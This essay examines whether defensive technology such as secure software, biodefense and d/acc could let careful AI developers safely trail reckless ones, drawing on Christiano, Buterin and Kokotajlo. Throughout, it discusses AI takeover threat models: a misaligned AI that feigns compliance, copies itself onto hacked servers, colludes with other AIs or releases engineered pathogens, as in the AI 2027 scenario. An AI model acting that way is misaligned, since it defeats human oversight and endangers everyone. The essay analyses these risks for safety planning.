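# Defense-dominant technology as an alternative to matching unsafe AI

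## The claim and the problem it answers

Some researchers and technologists argue that the world can stay safe from dangerous artificial intelligence even if careful developers don't all keep pace with reckless ones. They propose investing in protection, such as software with few exploitable flaws, early detection of new pathogens, and power grids that keep running under attack. If the protection were good enough, attacks by the world's most capable AI system would fail even if its owner were careless or the system were misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its makers and users never intended. A situation is defense-dominant when stopping an attack takes fewer resources than mounting it. The best-known program for creating such situations is d/acc, in which Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls for speeding up defensive, decentralizing technology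 rather than technology in general.

### Why safe AI usually has to compete

The proposal makes sense only if AI developers are racing one another. Making an AI system safe takes researchers, computing power and months of testing, and it can leave the system worse at some tasks. People in the field call this extra burden the alignment tax. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, divided it into lost performance, development expense, and delay before release. He proposed measuring lost performance by how much more computing power the safer model needs to match the unsafe one. If it must answer every question twice and keep the better answer, it uses twice the computing power, and the tax is 100 percent.

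Leike's concrete case is image generation. OpenAI launched its DALL·E 2 models with cautious safety measures that got in the way of some legitimate uses. Two competitors, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, launched with fewer such measures, and more people adopted them. The products differed in other ways, as Leike concedes, so the safety measures may not explain the result. Still, he thinks that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive in a market where customers can switch suppliers easily. (The tax can also be negative. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, to raw models of similar size.)

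Competitiveness is the requirement that a safe AI system do roughly as well as the unsafe systems it must coexist with. In *Desiderata for AI alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano remarks that anyone can avoid building an unsafe AI by building a spreadsheet instead, so what matters is how much they give up by avoiding it. He would count a method as successful if the extra resources it required, as a share of all resources, shrank toward zero as AI systems grew more powerful. He sets this standard because, where safety reduces efficiency, the most efficient systems will by default come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe, and a less prudent country may overtake one that holds back its AI industry out of caution.

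A safe AI system can be less competitive than an unsafe one in several ways. Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) separates training competitiveness, which is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the method without losing that lead, from performance competitiveness, which is whether the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) divides competitiveness into performance, cost and date. Date matters most for what follows, because the owners of a safe system that arrives a year late face a lag, a period in which someone else's AI is stronger than theirs.

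The AI company Anthropic has already changed its policy under this pressure. In September 2023 it publicly committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, but it dropped the commitment in February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund report the company's argument that if it slowed down while others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) added that some of the stronger safeguards it had once planned might be impossible for any company to achieve alone. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause, and they note that an escape clause had always made the commitment conditional, but they agree that the collective problem is real. In July 2026 Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*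 (2026) reported that US labs and policymakers fear the US would cede the frontier to China if it slowed down alone.

### The defensive answer

There are two usual responses to the alignment tax, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Alignment tax* credits to Christiano. One is to find ways to pay it, by persuading developers or by coordinating them so that nobody gains from refusing. The other is to make it smaller through research. The defensive answer leaves the tax where it is and tries to make falling behind less dangerous. As an argument it runs:

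1. Protective technology can make attacks fail, including attacks that an AI plans or carries out.
2. An unsafe AI that is ahead, or a person or state using one, needs successful attacks to turn its lead into control over everybody else.
3. So where the protection works, the lead does not become control.
4. Safer systems have to match unsafe ones only because a lead would otherwise become control.
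5. So safer, weaker systems need not catch up.

Most of the dispute is about step 1, but steps 2 and 4 also need defending. An AI might gain control by earning money, persuading people and making itself indispensable, without doing anything that looks like an attack. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if an AI can take over without doing anything illegal, nobody has the authority to stop it.

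Step 4 is too strong, because developers compete for customers as well as for survival. Better-protected hospitals and power stations would not have won DALL·E 2 any users, and they would not preserve the research position that Anthropic feared losing. A careful developer in a well-protected world would still feel commercial pressure to cut corners. If the argument works, though, losing the commercial race would no longer mean losing control of the future.

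### The offense-defense balance as a cost ratio

Whether protection can make attacks fail depends on the offense-defense balance, a term from nearly fifty years of writing about conventional and nuclear war. An essay in The Course Correct, a newsletter, defines it as the cost to the attacker of carrying out an attack, divided by the cost to the defender of protecting itself against that attack. With A for the first cost and D for the second, the balance is

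B = A / D

and a value above 1 favors defense. If the ratio stays constant as both sides spend more, a defender can hold when its resources are at least the attacker's resources divided by B.

If an attacker has 100 units of money, labor and computing power, and the balance favors defense 5 to 1, each unit of defense cancels five units of attack, so a defender can hold with 20 units. If the balance favors offense 2 to 1, each unit of defense cancels only half a unit of attack, so the defender needs 200 units.

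The ratio can change with the level of spending. The models in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* favor offense when spending is low and defense when it is high. The ratio also depends on the attacker, the defender and the attacker's aim, so a technology has no single ratio. The Course Correct illustrates this with two invented countries, one of them mountainous. Seizing half of the mountainous country costs the invader three times what the defense costs, a balance of 3 to 1. Seizing all of it might lower the balance to 1 to 1, because a small population would have to spread itself thin.

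Two changes that matter a great deal for AI can each shift the ratio of the attacker's cost to the defender's from 5:1 to 1:2. The first is a change in the attacker's aim. Suppose breaking into a building costs 5 and guarding it costs 1. If the attacker needs only one building out of ten and can choose which, the defender has to guard all ten, and pays 10 against the attacker's 5. The second is better AI for the attacker. Suppose it cuts the cost of a break-in from 5 to 0.5, while guarding the building still costs 1. In either case, a defender who could once hold with a fifth of the attacker's resources now needs twice as much as the attacker, though neither side's budget has changed.

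A defender can be weaker than an attacker because it has fewer resources or because it has worse AI, and the claim concerns the second case. An advantage in one can offset a disadvantage in the other. A government with last year's AI may still have far more money, staff, legal access to computers and public credibility than an attacker with this year's, so it can afford to defend itself even if defense costs more than attack. But a favorable cost ratio supports the claim only if the cost of attack was measured with the attacker using its better AI.

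### Four things people mean by "defense wins"

People who say that defense wins, or could, may mean any of four things.

Proponents may mean that the defender wins when both sides have equally capable AI. This is the most modest version of the claim, and it would be good news if true. But it doesn't help a careful developer who has fallen behind, because that developer has given up equal capability.

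They may mean that a weaker defender can hold against a stronger attacker. The claim has to specify how much weaker, because holding out against an AI three months ahead is very different from holding out against one three years ahead. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, a short post, disputes the claim most directly. It argues that a defensive AI needs broadly all the capabilities of the misaligned AI it defends against, so weak AI cannot defend against strong AI. The post makes one exception, for protection that rules out a whole category of attack at once. For example, formally verified software comes with a mathematical proof that it behaves as specified, so its makers do not have to find each flaw before an attacker does.

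A third meaning is deterrence. A defense can deter without being able to stop every attack, as long as failure is likely enough, and its consequences bad enough, that the attacker decides not to try. Success then depends less on the strength of the defense and more on the attacker's fears and calculations, about which defenders usually know little. The Course Correct doubts that protective technology will produce much deterrence.

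The fourth is that defense gives us more time. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* suggests that protective measures could prevent or delay a takeover. Delay is very valuable if it leads to an international agreement or a safe system that has caught up with unsafe AI. But a plan that relies on the safe system catching up still requires matching unsafe AI, only later.

The claim in step 5 needs the weaker-defender version. Deterrence can replace it against attackers who have something to lose. Delay supports a more limited conclusion, that a careful developer can safely be late by some definite amount. In practice, that may be all a developer needs. If the alignment tax is six months, for example, the defenses need to hold against an attacker six months ahead. But if the AI that is ahead also speeds up the work on its successor, the gap may widen while the defenses stay the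 same.

### Three kinds of attacker

Defenses also differ in whom they stop. A person misusing AI, a rival state or company, and a misaligned AI might all release the same pathogen or break into the same network, but they have different resources and different things to lose.

An individual attacker usually has little money, few helpers and only publicly available AI, while the authorities may well have better AI. Fairly simple barriers can work against such a person. For example, firms that make DNA to order can refuse suspicious customers, which is a real obstacle to someone without a laboratory. Because the defender in these cases generally isn't behind, such successes are weak evidence about how defenders would do when they are.

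A state with its own laboratories does not need to order DNA from anyone, and it can outspend most defenders and keep trying for years. But it has cities, trade and a reputation to lose, so deterrence and diplomacy can influence it. Rivalry between states complicates this, because either side may strike first and each watches what the other builds. In The Course Correct's story, one country builds impenetrable walls against its neighbors. One neighbor had held back from using biological weapons mainly because it feared the disease would spread back over the border, and the walls remove that fear.

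A misaligned AI may have no population to protect and no territory for an enemy to threaten. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an AI that ignores the law can copy itself onto any server it breaks into and pay for help with stolen money, whereas a defensive AI has owners who are liable for what it does. Deterrence may be weak too. The post cites the philosopher Toby Ord's point that a model expecting its makers to replace it within months might act as soon as it had any chance of winning. The attacker may also already be running the systems that the defenders rely on. In a discussion of *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, an exchange over a published scenario of AI takeover, one commenter raised the possibility that AIs that had formed a coalition would fail to produce the protective technology people asked them for, or would produce poor versions of it.

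### What would count as evidence

Contests would support the claim if the attacker had a better AI by a known margin, seriously tried to win, and failed. A single contest would show little, but a series at growing margins would show how far the defender's AI can lag before the defense fails. A developer could then compare that lag with the delay its own safety work causes. The attacker would also have to be free to choose the weakest target, as a real attacker would be.

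The claim would be much weaker if a stronger attacker broke through protection that was installed and working, or if the cost of defense rose faster than the cost of attack as the attacker's AI improved. Weak defense in a single domain may also be enough to undermine it. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* states as its "single domain theorem" that if offense can win in just one domain sufficient for takeover, the entire defense fails. On that view, excellent software security would not make up for having no defense against an engineered pathogen.

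Cases where defenders win with equal or better AI support only the equal-capability version of the claim. A tool that repairs software flaws in a laboratory shows what defenders could do, but they may not do it in practice. *The dual-use gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that defensive AI could advance faster than offensive AI and still not reach small organizations, local governments and volunteers who maintain free software. Many of these are trailing-edge organizations, with old systems and few security staff, and attackers who can choose their targets will look there first. A period with few attacks is also hard to interpret, because an attacker that expects to be stronger next year has a reason to wait.

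## Proposals to build defenses first

A defense has to be in place before the attack it is meant to stop, so people who want to rely on defenses care about the order in which technologies arrive. Their proposals range from general advice for research funders to designs for particular chips and operating systems. The proposals also differ in what a defender without the strongest AI would have to do, and several include no claim that such a defender could withstand an attack.

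### Changing the order of inventions

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom called for differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up helpful ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink, then at Oxford, and four co-authors turned the idea into advice for governments and funders, which they called differential technology development. They recommended speeding up technologies that defend people against a harm, make a dangerous technology safer to use, or replace it with something less risky, as solar panels replace coal. The advice works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and change when it arrives. Sandbrink and his co-authors think both are sometimes possible.

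This advice does not require the defender to have AI of any particular strength. For example, a good air filter catches a virus whether a student or a superhuman AI designed the virus.

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about science and technology, thinks steering development toward defense will be harder than it sounds. Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that it is often unclear which technologies count as defensive. Many countries have described their nuclear weapons as defensive, and a government can kill people by withholding a vaccine. Nielsen also asks who will pay. Safety is a public good, so whoever supplies it usually earns much less than it is worth to everybody else. The makers of the Covid-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and he thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times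 the profit.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, offered a more modest plan in 2025. She argued that nobody can permanently stop a dangerous AI capability from spreading, because the cost of reproducing it falls quickly once one company has reached it. But that first success warns others that the capability is coming. Toner calls the time before it becomes widely available an adaptation buffer, and she wants governments and companies to use it to prepare. For instance, if a leading model turned out to help amateurs make a pathogen, governments could use the buffer to tighten the screening of DNA orders. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 applied similar reasoning to software flaws.

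The buffer only exists if the leading company is careful with its AI. Defenders then have time to prepare before attackers who are behind them catch up. But if the strongest AI belongs to a reckless developer, or is itself misaligned, the attacker has the head start. Toner's plan is therefore a good answer to misuse by people with older AI, but it doesn't show that a careful developer can safely fall behind.

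Either plan could also fail if AI speeds up research on weapons more than research on protection. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) leave open whether this would happen as AI does more of the work of AI research. In their hopeful example, forecasting is easier to automate than the skills that help people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so defenders would have better warning of attacks at any given level of danger. In their worrying example, safety research lags because safety is hard to measure, particularly if AI systems hide their misbehavior. Many capabilities, such as finding software flaws, help both attackers and defenders. The outcome then depends on whether defenders can use them before harmful uses spread.

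Faster research may not shorten the other steps either. Chan and colleagues note that institutions already take years to understand a new technology and respond to it. Designing a vaccine in an afternoon doesn't help much if manufacturing and approval still take a year. To replace guesses with data, they want AI companies to test their systems on safety research and capabilities research, survey staff about how much AI speeds up each, and run randomized trials where possible.

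### Secure software and many watchers

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017), Peterson, Miller and Duettmann proposed a much more ambitious plan for surviving advanced technology without handing power to a central authority. Their paper, written at the Foresight Institute, covers engineered diseases, molecular machines and artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that exceeds people at every intellectual task. They treat secure software as the foundation for everything else because, they argue, an AGI loose on the internet will find flaws in the systems it meets, and only rules that those systems can enforce will restrain it.

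Most of the techniques they recommend date from the 1960s and 1970s. In capability-based security, for example, a program can use only the files and devices for which it holds an unforgeable token, so an attacker who takes over one program gains little else. Their best example of a secure foundation is seL4, the formally verified core of an operating system. It survived a full-scale simulated attack that, they write, no other software had withstood. The proof assumes that the hardware behaves as its designers modeled it.

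Defenders can build secure software with weaker AI than anything else in the plan requires, because a sound proof that the software is secure also holds against a stronger attacker. Such an attacker has to get in through the hardware, the users, or software that the proof doesn't cover.

It is difficult to get people to adopt it, because trillions of dollars' worth of existing systems rest on foundations that nobody can secure. Peterson and colleagues want secure systems to develop alongside the old ones and slowly replace them, as personal computers replaced mainframes. They don't expect fear to speed this up. A small software project can skimp on security because attackers prefer bigger targets, and by the time it is big, it has the resources to manage its weaknesses without removing them. They expect organizations to respond to a major breach by putting even more effort into the familiar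 methods that failed. They also foresaw attack software that discovers zero-days, flaws unknown to anyone who could fix them, while in contact with its target, and they thought existing systems would not survive it. Their most urgent recommendation was to upgrade the software that runs the electric grid.

Peterson and colleagues propose defending against engineered diseases and hostile molecular machines with an active shield, an idea they borrow from the engineer Eric Drexler. Machines deployed throughout the world would detect and respond to attacks, and would also monitor one another and act against any that malfunctioned. The design would be open to inspection, and every country would switch the system on at the same moment. Engineers can simulate such machines long before they can build them, so there might be years to agree on a design. But the first country able to build the system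 could attack the others before they had their own. Even countries that wanted peace might strike first, for fear that another would. Peterson and colleagues say they see no simple answer to this.

For AGI itself, they want many parties to deploy many systems at once, each serving different ends, so that no system can dominate and most gain by cooperating. They prefer this to building a single AGI with the right goals. They argue that people who can give the first AGI the right goals must also be able to stop it from seizing power, so they might as well distribute the technology widely.

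Even if that is true, it covers only the AGI those people control, not a rival's. The balance also requires the AGIs to be roughly equal, so this part of the plan depends on matching rivals' AI. Peterson and colleagues themselves think a sudden takeoff, in which one AGI leaves everything else behind, is more likely than a gradual one.

### d/acc and its four fields

Buterin set out d/acc in *My techno-optimism* (2023), an essay meant to find common ground between people who want all technology to speed up and people who fear where AI is going. The "d" stands for defensive, and also for decentralized, democratic and differential. Buterin links these ideas by arguing that where defense is easy, people can govern themselves without submitting to a powerful protector. His examples are the Swiss and the stateless peoples of upland Southeast Asia, who were protected by mountains, and the peoples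 of the Eurasian steppe, who had no such barriers and suffered conquest and despotism. He wants technology to give everyone the kind of protection that mountains gave the Swiss.

He divides defense into four fields. Two protect against physical threats, one against large ones such as armies and the other against small ones such as viruses. The other two protect against hostile information. He calls this cyber defense when reasonable people would agree on who the attacker is, as with a stolen wallet, and information defense when they might not, as with an alleged lie.

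For large-scale physical defense, Buterin cares more about resilience than missile shields. Most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains, so he wants homes and villages to be able to produce their own power and food. His model is Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine online during the Russian invasion. He is wary of weapons work, and said in a 2024 interview, *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, that people who enter the field because of one war cannot know which war their work will be used in a year later.

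The most detailed plan is for biological defense. Buterin wants to clean indoor air with filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light, monitor wastewater for new pathogens, and develop vaccines that local facilities can make and people can give themselves as a nasal spray. His goal is to make a vaccine widely available less than a month after an outbreak. Balvi, a fund that grew out of an accidental windfall of cryptocurrency in 2021, pays for work on much of this and requires the results to be open source. In the interview, Buterin guessed that many of the missing pieces would cost governments at most $5 billion.

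He tested the idea on a hypothetical plague that kills 45 percent of the people it infects. Its reproduction number (R0), the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune, is 18. To stop it, protective measures would have to prevent more than 17 of every 18 infections, or about 94 percent. If clean air alone prevented 80 percent, each case would still infect 3.6 people, and masks and isolation would have to prevent about 72 percent of the remaining infections. So even a well-prepared world would need most people to cooperate, although they would have far less to do than people in an unprepared world.

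Buterin's proposals for cyber defense include hardened operating systems, secure chips inside phones, and browsers that isolate each application from the rest of the machine. He also wants wider use of zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove something, such as their citizenship, without revealing anything else. As evidence that strong security is possible, he points out that anyone able to hack the right wallets could anonymously steal hundreds of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, yet most of it has remained safe for over a decade. This is a real test against motivated human thieves, but it is weak evidence of how well security would hold against an attacker with better AI than anyone else.

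His favorite example of information defense is Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that attaches corrections to posts. It shows the notes that people across the political spectrum approve of, so no authority has to decide what is true.

The builders in all four fields are open-source programmers, start-ups and scientists, and many have no obvious way to earn money from the work. Buterin's follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), partly answers Nielsen's question about payment. In a scheme he calls deep funding, jurors answer small questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to some outcome, because people are bad at judging what a project is worth to humanity. Competing AI models fill in the comparisons that the jurors didn't make, and the models that best match the jurors' answers get the most weight. This might divide money sensibly, but someone still has to provide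 it.

Buterin never claimed in 2023 that the four fields would stop a superintelligent AI. He wrote that they did not yet address it, and that no group of people working with hand-operated tools could hold its own against a mind a thousand times faster. He also rejected the two usual remedies. One is a single international project to build such an AI safely. In nine out of nine polls of his Twitter followers, most preferred a ten-year delay for everybody to a monopoly held by anybody. (Nielsen objects that the followers of a cryptocurrency founder are likely to dislike central control.)

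The other remedy is a balance among many AIs, much as Peterson and colleagues had proposed. Buterin thought such a balance would be unstable, citing his experience with Ethereum, whose developers try to keep any one program from running most of the network. It took deliberate effort to bring the most popular program's share down from over 70 percent to under 45 percent. Once AIs are stronger than people, he wrote, nothing will be able to push them back into balance. He hoped people would merge with AI, starting with tools that keep a person involved at every step and moving on to brain implants. Merging is a way to keep up with the strongest AI, so the founding essay of d/acc does not rely on weaker defenders.

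### Liability and a pause on hardware

By January 2025 Buterin had moved closer to relying on defense. He lists three ways an AI might take over, by hacking computers, releasing a plague or persuading people, and matches each with a defensive field. In his view, the best objection to his first essay was that if strong AI is only a few years away, there may be no time to build all these defenses, and speeding up good technology is not enough without slowing down bad technology. *d/acc* contains two proposals for gaining time.

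The milder proposal is legal liability. Buterin would start with the people who use AI, because they decide what it does and liability would lead them to prefer tools that obey them. Many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe, so he would extend liability to the companies that offer AI services and those that develop the models. He would also make the owners of hijacked equipment liable. If an AI broke into a laboratory's machines and used them in an attack, the laboratory would owe damages, which would give such owners a reason to improve security beforehand. This would put the most pressure on trailing-edge organizations, but some of them are insecure because they lack skilled people, which the threat of a lawsuit wouldn't fix. Buterin concedes that liability would not reach militaries, which he considers the most likely source of an AI disaster.

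If liability were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would contain a component that stops them unless three international bodies all sign an approval each week. The same signatures would cover every chip, so nobody could shut down only one country's machines, and governments could not easily exempt their armies. The scheme would not cover consumer devices.

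This proposal could help weaker defenders by limiting the attacker. Buterin says that a ten- to hundredfold cut in computing power could easily decide whether a runaway AI wins or loses. With the pause in place, defenders would face an AI with sharply reduced resources, which is much easier than holding off one that keeps growing. He calls both proposals temporary because he expects whatever needs a supercomputer today to run on a laptop about five years later, so defenses would have to be ready by then.

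The pause is in tension with his politics. In the 2024 interview, half a year earlier, he had warned that any system strong enough to enforce a pause would attract people who wanted it for other purposes, such as banning genetic enhancement. The weekly signatures remove the danger of selective enforcement, but three institutions would still be able to switch off the world's industrial AI.

### Hardening targets or hunting attackers

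Because Buterin dislikes central control, he would rather make targets hard to hurt than pursue everyone who might hurt them. A more secure internet gives governments less need to invade people's privacy to catch each hacker, and fast vaccines give them less reason to go after people who spread disease. In *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, his 2025 reply to a scenario of AI takeover, he asked for defenses that "armor the sheep" instead of ones that "hunt down all the wolves". A country that hunts threats beyond its borders alarms other countries, and a powerful AI might take over the surveillance system and use it for its own attack.

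Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is the main reason to doubt that defensive technology can be enough. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, and suggests that if people keep drawing they may pull out a technology that devastates civilization by default. In one of his thought experiments, anyone can make a nuclear weapon from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Defensive technology could not protect cities from such weapons, and Bostrom argues that civilization might survive a technology like this only with policing effective enough to stop nearly every attempt before it succeeds. His example is a "freedom tag" that everybody wears and that continuously uploads video and audio for machines to interpret. Buterin quotes the passage as an example of what he wants to avoid.

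Nielsen thinks the biggest gap in d/acc is that it doesn't address how to avoid discovering "recipes for ruin", trivially easy ways to wreck civilization that nobody has yet found. If such recipes exist, he thinks the only sensible policy is not to discover them. Nobody knows whether they exist, and if they don't, he finds d/acc very sensible.

Peterson and colleagues estimate that preventing biological attacks would take monitoring on the scale of a surveillance state, and they point out that existing monitoring has not even stopped the illegal drug trade, which moves huge sums of money. As a compromise, they propose a network of automatic monitors that reveal nothing to any person until they detect something on a list that everyone has agreed on in advance. Thinthread, an early American experiment with this approach, kept people's data encrypted until a judge found probable cause. The National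 Security Agency canceled it shortly before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and eventually replaced it with a similar system that lacked those protections.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the takeover scenario, agrees in his reply to Buterin that armor is better where there is a choice, but says that often there isn't one. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers because it isn't feasible to give everyone enough body armor to make killing impossible. He would choose between the two approaches threat by threat.

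In the murder example, police can hunt murderers because they have more people, weapons and information than almost any murderer. Pursuers generally need to be stronger than their targets, so a defender with weaker AI has to get most of its safety from armor and may have no defense against threats that armor can't stop. The post *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* suggests that such threats will be common, because destroying things has always been easier than keeping them in order and because a small advantage in intelligence may give a very large advantage in attack.

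Kokotajlo puts superintelligence itself in the same category as murder. He thinks the world might tolerate misaligned AIs weaker than the best ones, but that the most powerful AIs at any given time have to be aligned.

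## Arguments about whether a defender can be weaker than the attacker

Two arguments suggest that a careful developer may have some room to fall behind, contrary to Kokotajlo's rule that the most powerful AIs must always be aligned. In 2019 Paul Christiano asked how much of the future people could keep if they held most of the world's resources and a misaligned AI held a small share. In 2025 Buterin asked whether the owners of the second-strongest AI could protect the world from the strongest. Only Buterin's argument is directly about a weaker defender, because his defenders have worse AI than the attacker, while Christiano's have equally good AI and more resources. Christiano's argument is still relevant because he lists ways a rich majority could lose, and protective technology could prevent some of them.

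### Ninety-nine groups against one AI

Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, imagines that a misaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and people control the other 99 percent. People could split into 99 groups, each as rich as the AI. If each group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each should end up with as much influence as the AI, so the groups together should have 99 percent of all influence. Christiano took the argument from Jessica Taylor, who had analyzed games in which players divide a fixed total. Her theorems cover only a few kinds of game, so they don't prove the result for the real world.

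The argument rests on Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has a comparable strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its owners can decide later what to do with it, as they can with money, land or computers. People need this flexibility because they don't yet know what they want in the long run, whereas an AI that only wants to make paperclips already knows.

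The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In some symmetrical games the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make a harmless extra move and then use that strategy. Christiano expects an aligned AI to find good strategies the same way a misaligned AI does, not by spying on it. If a misaligned AI could get rich by running data centers, an aligned AI could do the same and pay the profits to its owners.

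The assumption therefore requires people to have AI about as capable as their opponent's. Christiano's first exception, which he considers the most important, is that people might learn to build smart AI without learning to align it. Building a very smart AI would then work very well for anyone who wanted paperclips but would not help people with other goals.

Christiano's savings example gives a rough idea of how much a majority could lose. People spend much of what they have on living well now, while a misaligned AI may care only about the future. If the AI invests its whole 1 percent and people invest a tenth of their 99 percent, the AI owns 1 part in 10.9 of the total invested, or about 9 percent. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage and thinks a majority might win some of it back, for example by taxing savers.

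The same arithmetic applies to a gap in AI quality, though Christiano doesn't use it that way. If people invest everything but their AI gains only a tenth as much influence from each dollar as the misaligned AI does, the misaligned AI again ends up with about 9 percent. If their AI gains only a hundredth as much, the misaligned AI ends up with just over half. So a large majority could get by with somewhat worse AI, provided that influence grows in proportion to what each side invests. A successful attack breaks that proportion, because people killed in a plague lose their influence even if they owned 99 percent of the world's wealth.

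### What people can't copy

Five of Christiano's eleven exceptions bear on defense.

The most physical argument is that human bodies are fragile. An AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems that people rely on, and people couldn't make the same threat in return. He adds that machines have weaknesses too, because they depend on complicated infrastructure. In the extreme case, people could put some humans into storage and revive them later, though he thinks this will almost certainly never be necessary.

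If an aligned AI does whatever its owner wants, an attacker can also redirect it by persuading the owner to want something else. Owners could protect themselves by talking to others only in tightly controlled settings, but Christiano suspects people would find this much harder to accept than physical isolation.

Threats of destruction favor the side with less to lose. An AI that gets little value from the world as it is can credibly threaten to destroy it, and people might give up resources to prevent that. People would gain little by making the same threat, because they wouldn't want to carry it out.

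An actor that doesn't much mind the risk of killing everyone also has an advantage, because it can use dangerous technology that others avoid. Christiano thought this was a small problem, since it is much easier to cause extinction deliberately than by accident. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about alignment, replied that deliberate attempts should then be counted too, as some people might want to end all life to end suffering. Christiano agreed that anyone who wants a barren universe has an advantage.

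The last of the five is coordination. AIs may have goals they can state exactly, so several of them could easily agree on a compromise and act as one. If misaligned AIs formed an efficient coalition with 1 percent of the resources, people might fail to form 99 equally efficient coalitions with the rest. Christiano thinks people have reasonable ways around this, such as dividing the gains from joint projects fairly and arguing later about how to use them.

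A misaligned AI could exploit all five of these without being smarter than the defending AI. Better AI might help people coordinate, but they would still be vulnerable to viruses. Vaccines and clean air would address that more directly, so some protective technology would make Christiano's assumption closer to true.

### Wei Dai's objection and the power of a majority

Wei Dai also raised a broader objection. Christiano hopes to build corrigible AI, which keeps its user in control and accepts correction. Such an AI serves the user's short-term preferences, while a misaligned AI can apply superhuman planning directly to its long-term goal. Wei Dai sees a fundamental tension here, because an AI that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one that doesn't, and people may be unable to understand a subtle strategy, let alone adopt it. He compares this to playing chess against a superhuman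 AI. He might see his opponent getting into better positions, but he couldn't do anything about it unless he let an AI of his own, playing only to win, choose every move.

Christiano answered that he meant preferences broader than "start a car company." An owner could ask for money and continued control over it, or more generally for influence to use later. The AI's judgment of which resources were worth having would reflect everything the misaligned AIs knew, because its training would draw on an even smarter AI. Wei Dai still suspected that "short-term" meant narrow wishes when Christiano argued for safety and broad ones when he argued for competitiveness, and the two did not reach agreement.

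Wei Dai's objection matters less for defense than for an open-ended race for influence. People can say what they want from a power station and check whether they are getting it, without understanding any long plan. The objection is stronger if the attack is itself a long plan that people don't recognize.

Christiano concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption isn't strictly true but is a good enough approximation to reason with. Some readers thought his list of exceptions had refuted it. He ends by noting that, even if the assumption fails, a large majority can stop a minority from doing something harmful instead of copying it, for example by agreeing to shut down any misaligned AI. To do that, people must know which AI is misaligned and act while they still control the power plants and data centers.

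### Buterin's case for the second-strongest AI

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which people miss that chance. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research, and each generation of its AI is more capable and harder to supervise. Agent-4 works against its makers while pretending to comply, and it tries to shape its successor, Agent-5. In the worse of the two endings, people come to trust these systems, and an AI called Consensus-1 ends up running the world. In mid-2030 it infects almost everyone with a dozen slow, silent pathogens, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones to kill the survivors.

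Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) accepts most of the AI 2027 scenario for the sake of argument but disputes its account of how the leading AI kills humanity. He objects that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves barely improves, even though medicine in the scenario has cured cancer and aging by 2029. If the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can also fit buildings with sensors, germ-killing lamps and air filters by that year. He estimates that these measures, combined with quick warnings to infected people and stronger immune systems, could cut the spread of airborne disease ten- to twentyfold. He adds that constant genetic sequencing of the environment would make it hard for a new pathogen to spread unnoticed.

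He thinks a biological war would be extremely dangerous whatever people did, and he doesn't expect them to win one cleanly. He is counting on deterrence. If an attack would probably fail at least in part, an AI that already holds a powerful position has a strong reason not to try. Deterrence is more plausible for Consensus-1 than for an AI whose makers are about to replace it, because Consensus-1 has so much to lose. But an AI in that position could gain control without attacking anyone, so deterrence would protect people's lives better than their control of the future.

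According to Buterin, the protections could save more than a small community of hobbyists only under three conditions.

The first is that local authorities, whether human or AI, must run physical security, and Consensus-1 must not control them all. Buterin thinks this could go either way. Some countries have centralized police and others don't, but he expects powerful AI to force everyone to rebuild physical security anyway. Governments might lazily leave it all to the contractor Palantir, or choose local and open-source systems.

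The second condition is that Consensus-1 can't hack every country's defenses at once. Many security professionals think truly secure software is unachievable. Buterin believes that defense eventually wins, because once good bug-finding AI is openly available, developers can run it on their code before release and find the flaws before attackers do. An attacker who alone had such a tool would find many flaws at first. He expects some bugs to survive because human intentions are complicated, and others because companies prefer new features to fewer bugs. He argues that neither reason applies to the critical code that keeps people alive.

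His evidence for this is thin. He cites a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, which he got by asking an AI research tool for a survey. He also argues from the scenario itself, in which a hundred million superintelligent copies think 2,400 times as fast as a person. If they couldn't write code free of such flaws, he says, superintelligence would be much less powerful than the scenario assumes. That is a good reason to think secure software would be possible in such a world, but it doesn't show that the AIs able to write it would be working for the defenders.

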